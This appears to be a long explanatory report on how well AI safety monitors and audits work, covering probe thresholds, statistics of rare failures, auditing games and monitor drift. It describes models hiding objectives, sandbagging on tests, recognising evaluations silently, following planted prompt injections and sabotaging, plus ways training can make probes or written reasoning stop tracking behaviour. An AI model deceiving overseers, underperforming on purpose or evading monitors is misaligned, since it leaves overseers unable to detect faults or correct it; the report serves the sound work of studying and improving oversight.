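In October 2026, Gao, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, tested whether monitors with good AUROCs still work at a threshold fixed in advance. In each of four settings, Gao trained the monitors on one part of the data, used another to set thresholds for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10% at 95% confidence, and tested the monitors on a third without changing the thresholds. Each setting had a monitor based on observable text and context, another based on activations, and a joint monitor that combined them. Gao also set a minimum recall of 80% before looking at results for any threshold.

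The high-stakes setting used the benchmark of McKenzie and colleagues. In the refusal setting, the monitor had to predict, before Llama-3.2-3B wrote anything, whether the model would refuse a request. The other two settings used agents built on Qwen2.5-7B. In AgentDojo, a tool's output contains a planted instruction, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. In ST-WebAgentBench, a web agent works in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records, and the monitor had to predict before each browser action whether the task would fail.

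These are the results for the joint monitors:

| Setting | Harmless cases for the threshold | AUROC | Recall at 5% and 10% budgets | Actual false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% and 74.2% | 0.7% and 2.3% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% and 78.2% | 2.4% and 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% and 57.9% | 0% and 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold possible | No threshold possible |

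No monitor reached 80% recall at both budgets. In the first two settings, adding the activations to the text monitor raised recall at the 5% budget from 37.8% to 64.2% on high-stakes messages and from 61.3% to 71.9% on refusals. Some of the refusal requests had appeared in the training data, but recall was about the same, at 70.7%, on the 762 that hadn't.

AgentDojo had the widest gap between ranking and detection. A secondary monitor, which averaged activations over the agent's whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. Of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instruction at least once, it caught none at the 5% budget and four at the 10% budget. By the formula above, its true recall at the 5% budget is probably below 7.6%. The agent attempted each case ten times, and the threshold had to be high enough for the highest-scoring harmless attempt in a case. This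 is a stricter requirement than ranking single attempts well.

The thresholds for the main AgentDojo monitors were meant to keep false alarms within 10%, but on 75 cases with harmless attempts, the activation monitor raised 14 false alarms (18.7%) and the text and joint monitors raised 15 each (20.0%). Chance is unlikely to explain this. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the activation monitor would have had about a 0.17% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms. The two sets of cases used the same model and benchmark but different user tasks.

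An overall rate can also hide large differences between groups. At the 5% budget, everything the main AgentDojo monitors caught came from tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging app. Both of the text monitor's false alarms also came from Slack tasks, so its false-alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

In ST-WebAgentBench, no monitor had a valid threshold because the calibration part had too few harmless task templates. It had 23, but a 10% false-alarm budget needs 29 and a 5% budget needs 59. The 2,237 recorded steps in the test part didn't help, because the unit was the template, not the step. Without a valid threshold, a monitor never raises an alarm, so its false-alarm rate is automatically zero. Gao counts this as an abstention, not a success.

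### Too little data, poor separation and no transfer

Gao distinguishes three reasons an alarm policy can fail. There may be too few harmless cases to certify a threshold, as in ST-WebAgentBench. The scores may not separate bad cases from the highest-scoring harmless ones well enough for any threshold to catch sufficient bad cases. Or a properly certified threshold may not transfer to the test conditions, as with AgentDojo at the 10% budget. Only a shortage of data has a simple remedy. In the refusal setting, recall was still too low in a later analysis that set aside more of the data for calibration.

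The high-stakes result probably reflects both too little data and poor separation. The calibration set had only 69 harmless messages, so the 5% threshold had to sit at the highest score among them, and the joint monitor raised false alarms on only 0.7% of the test messages. At the 10% budget, it raised false alarms on 2.3% and caught 74.2% of the bad cases. A threshold that produced 5% false alarms on this test set would therefore have caught at least 74%, compared with the reported 64%. That is still below 80%, but the small calibration set explains part of the gap.

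Poor separation also explains why comparing AUROCs can lead a developer to choose the wrong monitor. In an exploratory experiment on refusals, Gao trained the activation monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. The improvement may not be reliable, because Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

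The audit is small, with a single author, and its monitors had to predict the behaviour of models with only 3 or 7 billion parameters. The work on high-stakes messages and refusals reused benchmarks whose results Gao already knew. AgentDojo had 38 bad cases when the plan required 40, and the activations in both agent settings came from just one layer. Gao chose the 80% requirement, and a company that uses probes as a first filter might accept less. Gao doesn't claim that the four settings are typical, but they do show that a good AUROC can coexist with any of the three failures, so an auditor has to check for all of them. Larger models might separate the cases better, but they wouldn't change the number of harmless cases needed for a threshold.

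### Very rare failures

Engineers ran into the limits of clean tests long before language models. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours for critical aircraft systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester could conclude about software that had run for a time t₀ without failing. If the tester starts with no opinion about its reliability, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is

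P = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

For t = t₀, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. A program would have to run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of lasting another billion.

A Bayesian calculation combines the test result with what the tester believed beforehand. A tester who already has good reason to trust the software can reach a much stronger conclusion, but then the test contributes very little. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a program's median time to failure is a million hours must already believe it is nearly that long. A developer's good record isn't enough to justify such a belief. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program ten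 times out of ten, and the tester knows nothing else about the method, the probability of success next time is 11/12.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion that year using classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

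Combining several imperfect safeguards doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because their failures may not be independent. Two monitors that each miss 1% of bad cases would together miss only one in 10,000 if their misses were independent. Butler and Finelli examined this assumption for redundant programs, where several teams write software to the same specification and the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict. A short test also can't establish independence. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies a joint failure about once in ten billion hours. Even if the true rate were once in ten million hours, a tester would probably see no joint failure in 100 years. Similarly,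 an auditor who wants to claim that two monitors together miss fewer than one bad case in 10,000 needs to test about 30,000 bad cases and find that at least one monitor raises an alarm on each.

Repairs help less as a system improves. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system that was repeatedly tested and repaired. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and those that remain take longer to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired system has to come from further testing. A probe retrained on the cases it missed also needs new tests, because the earlier clean results came from the old probe.

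Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the aviation standard would take about 16 days. They didn't think this exception applied to real-time software such as flight controls. A probe is a better candidate because an auditor can run it on many stored sessions at once, which makes the computation for three million cases feasible.

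Knowing the right answer for each case remains difficult. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers make very long tests possible, but argue that confidence then depends more on whether the test set-up and the method of judging each output are trustworthy. Tests of a deception probe judge its outputs against labels. If one label in 100 is wrong, a test can't establish a miss rate of one in a million, however many cases it has. Many people cite Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper for a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, but the two clarify that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence an assessor can collect about it.

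### Claims within reach

Most claims a developer would want to make about a monitor are far less demanding than the aviation standard. If a monitor catches all of 59 independent bad cases, an auditor can claim a miss rate below 5% for one kind of behaviour, such as a coding agent falsifying test results. If it catches all of 299, the auditor can claim a rate below 1%. Either claim covers only runs like those in the test, and runs in production may differ.

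A developer can certify much lower false-alarm rates because harmless sessions are plentiful. In the earlier example with 100 bad sessions in a million, half the alarms would be real if the false-alarm rate were about one in 10,500. Certifying a threshold for that rate takes about 31,500 harmless sessions. A few bad sessions can remain in the sample because they can only raise the threshold, which keeps false alarms within the limit but may lower recall.

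Even a claim that a harm occurs in fewer than one in a million sessions can sometimes be tested, if the harm leaves a reliable record. For example, a company can check its logs to see whether a coding agent has deleted production data without permission. After three million independent sessions without such a deletion, it could claim a rate below one in a million for that agent and that kind of work. The claim would be hard to make before release, because the company would need three million realistic sessions. Deception leaves no such record, so a similar claim about it would also need three million labels that an auditor could trust.

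## Is a silent monitor evidence that nothing is wrong?

Most monitors raise no alarm most of the time, so a developer usually has to interpret silence. Suppose the developer claims that a model has no hidden goal. One alarm refutes the claim if investigators look into it and confirm that the model has such a goal. A month without alarms supports the claim only to the extent that the monitor would have been likely to raise one if the model had a hidden goal.

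A claim about a rate takes a little more evidence to refute. Suppose the claim is that a coding agent deletes production data in at most one session in a million. If that is true, the chance of seeing any deletion in 1,000 independent sessions is at most about 0.1%. One confirmed deletion in 1,000 sessions is therefore strong evidence against the claim, but one in two million sessions is consistent with it.

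### Updating on silence

Bayes' rule puts a number on what silence is worth. Let p be the probability of a fault before anyone looks at the monitor, r the monitor's recall on that fault, and f its false-alarm rate. If the monitor raises no alarm, the probability of a fault becomes

P(fault | no alarm) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

The numerator is the chance that the fault is present and the monitor misses it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that there is neither a fault nor a false alarm.

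If the prior probability of a problem is p = 10%, and the monitor has a detection rate of r = 90% and a false alarm rate of f = 1%, silence lowers the probability of a problem to 0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99), or about 1.1%. An alarm would have raised it to 91%.

This assumes the monitor has 90% recall for every form the fault could take. If the fault has only a 60% chance of taking a form the monitor covers, and the monitor never reacts to the other forms, overall recall falls to 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% and the chance of a fault after silence is 4.9%. If the monitor raises alarms equally often with and without the fault (r = f), the chance of a fault after silence stays at the original 10%.

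Making a monitor more accurate barely makes up for missing coverage. Even if it caught every fault of the forms it covers and raised no false alarms, silence would still leave a 4.3% chance that something is wrong. Monitoring for longer doesn't help much either, because sessions with a fault of an uncovered form would be as quiet as sessions with no fault.

The overseer therefore needs to know recall across all the forms a fault could take:

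r = c·r_tested + (1 − c)·r_untested,

where c is the chance that the fault takes a form for which someone has built a test. Testing measures r_tested. Nobody has measured r_untested, and c is a guess, because it depends on faults that nobody has thought of. With c at 60% and r_tested at 90%, silence leaves 1.1% if r_untested is also 90%, 2.8% if it is 50%, and 4.9% if it is zero. More test cases of the known kinds would make the 90% more precise without narrowing that range.

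Good recall on several faults is also a poor predictor of recall on another. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did well on most of their model organisms but poorly on the one that underperforms at maths. Testing it only on the others would have given little warning of this.

### An audit of a model with a known fault

Researchers can learn something about r_untested from an auditing game, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another looks for it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in March 2025. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original team built the model. The team first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes,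 and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model.

The teams knew there was something to find, so p in the formula was 1 and a silent monitor couldn't lower it. A team whose first tools found nothing had good reason to keep looking. The auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is a fault and has to decide when to stop looking.

Two of the methods in the original paper avoid questioning the model as an assistant. One has the model write the user's next message, and 1.2% of these samples revealed something about the biases. The other has it continue a text about an assistant with strange habits, and 11.4% of those samples did. At the lower rate, an auditor who drew 100 independent samples would have a 30% chance of seeing no sign of the biases.

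Sheshadri and colleagues built a similar model from Llama-3.3-70B, with a different training method, and tried both techniques on it 100 times each. Once they had trained the model to resist questioning, almost no samples revealed anything. Suppose an auditor saw no revelation in 100 samples from this model and assumed that recall was still 11.4%, the rate measured on the original model. The formula, correctly applied, would cut a 10% suspicion to less than one in a million, even though the model had the hidden objective.

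Human teams can't replay the game once they know the answer, so *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from Anthropic, had AI agents play it many times. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. If the agents never report a goal that isn't there, a 10% probability of a hidden goal falls to 8.8% when a single agent reports nothing, and to 6.1% when the pooled system reports nothing. The detection rates may be too optimistic, because the researchers had also used the game to develop the agents.

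Another agent in the same project, built to search broadly for bad behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read many transcripts to pick them out. The agent's recall on unforeseen faults may differ from 70%, because researchers chose and planted all ten behaviours and real faults may be different. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes the same point about interpretability tools, which help people read a model's internals. Results on planted behaviours can depend heavily on how researchers trained them into the model, and it is unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to behaviours that arise on their own.

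### An audit with harmless models mixed in

A model is sandbagging when it hides its abilities during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published in December 2025 by AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes an exercise in which a red team gave a blue team five models, any of which might be harmless. The blue team had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests. Two of the models were sandbagging. They performed worse unless the input contained a particular trigger, so the red team could prove that they had the hidden ability.

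One of them, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on many tests. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. The three harmless models had habits or features meant to arouse suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team also had the original Llama model as a reference it knew to be harmless.

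In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running deception probes. It classified only Oak correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the harmless models and at 25% for Cedar, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It then classified Cedar and Maple correctly but reversed its correct classification of Oak, so it got two of the five right. Its stated probabilities were probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for sandbaggers and at most 50% for harmless models.

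| Method | Sandbagging models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious from Cedar; odd tool failures from Oak, but the reference model had similar ones | Frequent false alarms, even on Yew |
| Trying different prompts | Cedar improved less than some harmless models; Oak improved by 8 percentage points on hacking | Many prompts helped as much or more |
| Deception probes | High scores for Cedar; no useful signal for Oak | False alarms on Baobab and Maple |
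| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Large gains for Cedar; a gain of 35 points for Oak, measured only after the game | Baobab gained 10 points on a science test |
| Training on one correct answer from another test | Cedar improved; Oak didn't | The reference model also improved |
| Training models not to refuse | No gains | No gains |

The probes were arguably the best tool in the first phase. Cedar scored high on many tests compared with both ordinary conversations and the reference model. Later analysis showed that its scores fell when the red team's password unlocked its full ability. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the scores, partly because it couldn't be sure what the probes detected and had seen them raise false alarms on double negatives and repeated answer options. Maple's score turned out to be high only because it was compared with too few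 ordinary conversations.

Oak's probe scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it wasn't, so a silent probe would leave a 10% suspicion of sandbagging at 10%. The blue team discovered the problem with the probe without knowing whether Oak was sandbagging. It instructed each model to underperform and checked whether the probe score rose with the amount of underperformance. Oak's score didn't, so the team ignored that probe. Any overseer can run a check like this before treating a probe's silence as evidence. Passing it would show only that the probe reacts to instructed underperformance, and the evidence on deception probes suggests that spontaneous cases can be harder to detect.

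Training on one correct answer restored both sandbagging models' full performance on the test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* therefore recommends that developers train sandbagging away for now. This doesn't require knowing which models are sandbagging, though it may work less well on models that sandbag for reasons of their own. The project's two games involved only ten models and one blue team, too few to reliably estimate any method's recall.

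Anthropic's usual pre-release audit did better against an easier target. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. With only three saboteurs tested, the true miss rate could be as high as 63% (the 95% upper confidence bound). The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the paper limits its conclusion to overt sabotage.

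### Reading activations as text

The third audit examined Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model being prepared for release, so nobody had planted anything in it. One question was whether the model recognised tests without saying so. If it did, silence from a monitor that reads its written reasoning would be misleading, and good behaviour in the tests would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

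The auditors used a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation list h from one token and writes a short text z about it. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to recover h. Training rewards the pair for reducing the average squared error,

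‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The idea is that a text must contain information about h if another model can rebuild h from it. Nothing in the error term requires the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by another Claude model and penalised it for drifting too far from ordinary language.

To measure how often the model recognized tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of its responses and had the tool describe the activations at each one. They counted a response as test-aware if a grading model found recognition of a test in any of the 50 descriptions. On 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, this method flagged two, both of them conversations about designing tests. They treated this 4% rate as the approximate noise level.

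The measured rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its written output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% on real user conversations.

No one can check these rates against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions in ways that should affect the belief. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations. Pushing the activations towards or away from recognition of a test moved the rate in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the tool tracks recognition to some degree. But a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, partly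 because the rule of counting any one token in 50 is arbitrary.

The tool can also miss a signal that is present. In an evaluation of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the model stated outright that it suspected a test more often than the tool detected that suspicion. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and a random sample of 50 could easily miss the relevant passage. If the signal were present at 1% of tokens, such a sample would miss it about 60% of the time. But sampling doesn't explain all the misses, because the tool's descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it either.

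Reading every token would take a lot of compute, since each description takes about 500 tokens to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The choice of layer also matters. In the hidden-objective game, the tool's descriptions referred to reward-model bias when it read a layer just before the middle of the network. At a layer two-thirds of the way through, they included individual biases but not what those biases had in common. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs using the earlier layer, compared with less than 3% using other tools.

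The tool may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that it cannot describe. The reconstructions also recover only 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, so the text leaves out part of the model's state. Nobody knows whether that part matters for safety.

The opposite error is confabulation, in which the tool invents details. Its descriptions sometimes quote sentences that don't appear in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more often true when they described broad themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred over neighbouring tokens. They checked only claims about the text, because claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked against a transcript. In their models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation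 and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased on three families of open models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. It proposes a different training signal that limits the increase.

Two papers from October 2026 question the training objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a text can identify an activation without saying anything about what that activation does, just as a shelf number is enough to find a book but doesn't describe its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions from a closely related tool picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A probe may therefore be the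 better monitor for an overseer with one specific concern, while the autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to look for.

Auditors can often check what the tool finds. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user's first language was Russian, and researchers then found faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. When a description contains nothing alarming, auditors have no such lead.

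### Proving a negative

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the earlier paper on deception detectors with Smith, argued in May 2025 that it is extremely hard to prove from a model's internals that it isn't deceptive. A researcher who finds a mechanism for deception can examine and test it, but one who finds nothing may have missed it, and it isn't clear how much of the model they would have to understand to rule that out. Even if they understood 99% of the model, the mechanism could be in the remaining 1%. Theoretical work also shows that some deliberately planted faults can be computationally infeasible to detect.

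Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now expects that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will provide such safeguards for systems far more capable than people, though large amounts of research by AI systems could change that. One reply is that a developer who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest. Nanda accepts this in principle, but doubts that current methods of reconstructing a model's activations exclude everything that nobody understands.

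His argument is about near-certainty, and he still recommends combining imperfect tools, because each makes it harder for a deceptive model to go undetected and interpretability may catch what other methods miss. The formula supports combining them. Silence from one monitor with 54% overall recall lowers a 10% suspicion to 4.9%. If a second monitor with the same recall and false-alarm rate is also silent, and its errors are independent of the first's, the suspicion falls to 2.3%. If the two share a blind spot, it falls only to 4.4%. An overseer who already has a good probe may therefore gain more from a weaker tool of a different kind than from a second probe trained on the same data.

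A fall in the chance of a hidden fault from 10% to 2.3% is enough to change which model an auditor investigates next, but not enough for a developer who needs that chance to be 0.1% before release. For silence alone to lower it from 10% to 0.1%, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would need a recall of about 99.1% over every form the fault could take. An auditor could establish that recall with about 335 independent bad cases and no misses. That number is manageable, but the cases would have to include the kinds of fault that nobody has thought of.

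## Does the evidence survive a change in the model or its use?

A monitor's measured recall is specific to one version of a model, one kind of input and one training history. Developers release new versions every few months, and users give existing versions new kinds of work without notice. A test result can be a very poor guide to performance after such changes. In one set of experiments at Google DeepMind, a probe that missed 14% of short attacks missed 99% of long ones.

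### Longer inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks before Gemini 2.5 Flash answers them. The task is hard because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts. Some test prompts were far longer. The long harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code with a single request attached. The long attacks had a similar form.

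| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

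The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5 and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −1 and the probe misses the request. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but the weights must add up to 1, so enough ordinary tokens can still outweigh a few harmful ones.

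The redesigned probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. In the toy case, the best window scores 10 however long the prompt is. But a longer prompt also gives harmless tokens more chances to produce a high maximum. One design, which adds up the highest token scores, caught every long attack but raised false alarms on 82% of the long harmless prompts, compared with 1.1% of ordinary short ones. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but took 22 times the training resources.

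The linear probe and the redesigned one differed by about five percentage points on short prompts and by 96 points on long ones, so a developer who tested only on short prompts would have missed most of the difference. The redesigned probe fixed the problem with length, but it still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose emerges over several messages, and 42% of attacks that testers had deliberately disguised. It may have missed the multi-turn attacks because the training set contained only 41 of them. The prompted language model handled both changes better, but still not well, and missed 21% of the disguised attacks.

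Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the probes Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. They don't say which design or threshold Google chose, so we can't assume that the error rates in the table apply to the live product. Many of the results also have wide error bars.

A much smaller change of input can also matter. In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, a different set of user tasks pushed false alarms well past their certified limit.

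### New weights

Further training changes a model's weights, and so changes the activations that a probe takes as input. If an input that used to produce the activations h now produces h + δ, the score of a linear probe with weights w changes by w·δ, even though the probe itself is unchanged.

If a change to the model shifts the probe's scores by the same amount on every input, only the threshold is wrong. Suppose deceptive cases used to score 1.5 and honest ones −1.5, and training lowers every score by 2. The two groups now score −0.5 and −3.5. The AUROC is still 1, but recall at a threshold of 0 has fallen from 100% to zero. Moving the threshold to −2 would restore it.

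Recalibration doesn't help if the model now represents deception along a different direction. Let d be the gap between the average scores of the two groups, divided by the spread within each group. If the scores are normally distributed and the spread is equal in all directions, a turn of φ degrees gives

AUROC = Φ(d cos φ / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 3.35, the AUROC starts at 0.991. It falls to 0.88 after a turn of 60 degrees and to 0.5 after 90. Beyond that, honest cases score higher than deceptive ones more often than not. Training could also repurpose the old direction, so that it carries something unrelated, such as whether a piece of code will run. The probe would then raise alarms about that instead.

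Few measurements of stale probes have been published. In the blog post *The Probe Went Silent*, bigsnarfdude (2026) points out one in a chart from the *Obfuscation Atlas*, a paper by Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI. The model was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on a coding task, with no penalty for setting off a detector. The AUROC of "off-domain" deception probes, which have to carry over from one subject area to another, fell from 0.991 to 0.376. In the toy model above, that drop corresponds to a turn of about 98 degrees.

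The number comes second-hand and from one training task, so it shows that a probe can become outdated without anyone trying to defeat it, but not how often this happens. It also has more than one possible explanation, as the post's subtitle mentions "belief drift". If training changed what the model believed, some statements that researchers still labelled as lies may have become honest mistakes, which a probe that tracks belief should not flag. A developer who looked only at the number of alarms would have seen the same drop under either explanation, and might have mistaken it for an improvement in the model.

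Moving to a different model is a bigger change still. If the new model's activation lists have a different length, the old weights w don't fit, and the developer has to train a new probe. The method used to build a monitor may not work as well on the new model either. UK AISI found that its white-box monitor for sandbagging, which relied on a model's internals, was less accurate on Llama-3.3-70B than on a smaller model. This was partly because the larger model had a harder task and made more honest errors, which resembled sandbagging. But accuracy also fell when the larger model did simple tasks, and the institute couldn't yet explain why.

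### When a monitor becomes a training target

A developer with a working probe may want to use its score in training, by rewarding the model for activations that the probe rates as harmless. The danger is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training can lower the score by removing the bad behaviour, or by changing the model so that the score no longer tracks that behaviour.

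If training has pushed every score below the threshold without changing the behaviour, the probe raises no alarm whether or not there is a fault. The lack of an alarm is then no longer independent evidence against a fault, although the scores look more reassuring than before.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) tested whether this loss is inevitable, using small open models. For harmfulness, the researchers used a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B. At each step, the model wrote answers, probes scored the activations, and training adjusted the model to lower the scores. A second term in the training objective discouraged changes on ordinary requests. The researchers kept the probes fixed in one condition and refitted them after every model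 update in the other.

With fixed probes, the scores soon stopped tracking the behaviour, and harmfulness levelled off at a high value. With refitted probes, harmfulness fell substantially and honesty on MASK improved, while the models kept at least 95% of their performance on three general benchmarks. The Llama model rarely refused harmful requests and often reinterpreted them instead. For example, when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas.

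The researchers then trained a new probe on each finished model. Its AUROC was comparable to that of a probe trained on the original model, so a probe could still detect the property. This is good evidence against the view that developers must never train on internal signals. But the old probe's results still can't be relied on for the finished model, so the developer needs a new probe, with a new threshold and a new test of its recall. A new probe that separates labelled examples may also miss the kinds of bad behaviour that survived the training, and results from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters may not hold for much larger ones.

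A more cautious approach is to keep some monitors out of training. Taylor, presenting a report from AISI, recommends holding back the most informative and fragile signals, which should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the signals used in training.

Developers can also accidentally apply training pressure to a signal they use for monitoring. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses several incidents in which Anthropic did this to its models' written reasoning. Such training could make the reasoning misleading, so that it hides bad behaviour or makes a deliberate act look like a mistake. Later models could also be affected, because developers sometimes use one model's reasoning to start training the next. The training history relevant to a monitor therefore includes that of earlier models. Redwood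 Research notes that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on written reasoning, which limits the damage to the company's safety claims.

### Twenty ways to lose oversight

These changes are part of a wider pattern that Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues described for AISI in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026). They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and reviewed the literature. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and concluded that it depends on properties of current systems that are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes.

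Written reasoning is one such property. Today's systems also store memories and exchange messages in text, which people and other models can read. Future systems might store memories as lists of numbers, or keep updating their weights between sessions. Those updates would be a particular problem for probes, because test results would no longer describe a fixed version of the model. Taylor and colleagues regard methods that read a model's internals as a promising fallback, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

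The experts disagreed about four questions in particular:

- **Will models stop reasoning in text?** In a latent reasoning architecture, a model works through a problem entirely in its internal state. If such designs take over, overseers lose one of their strongest signals.
- **Is it enough to watch and block actions?** If so, a developer needs less evidence before release that the model itself can be trusted.
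- **Do honeypots mean anything?** A honeypot is a controlled scenario that tempts a model to misbehave. A model that recognises the scenario may behave well only because of that.
- **Does training a model to be honest about itself carry over to real use?** It might change behaviour only in the training environment.

A developer who expects written reasoning to disappear has to rely more on actions, honeypots or honesty training, and some of the experts doubt each of these. AISI warns that several pressures could compound, and that some loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure many of the properties involved.

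The report's ratings are judgements, not measured frequencies. "Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research. Taylor himself is fairly positive about the present. He thinks overseers can usually catch models that deliberately do bad things and find hidden goals that a model is aware of, but he worries that today's conditions may be unusually easy.

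### The decline of written reasoning

Reassuring results about models' written reasoning can quickly become outdated. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models could do little to control their reasoning text when asked. This was good news for monitoring, because a model that can't control its reasoning on request probably can't alter it to satisfy a monitor either.

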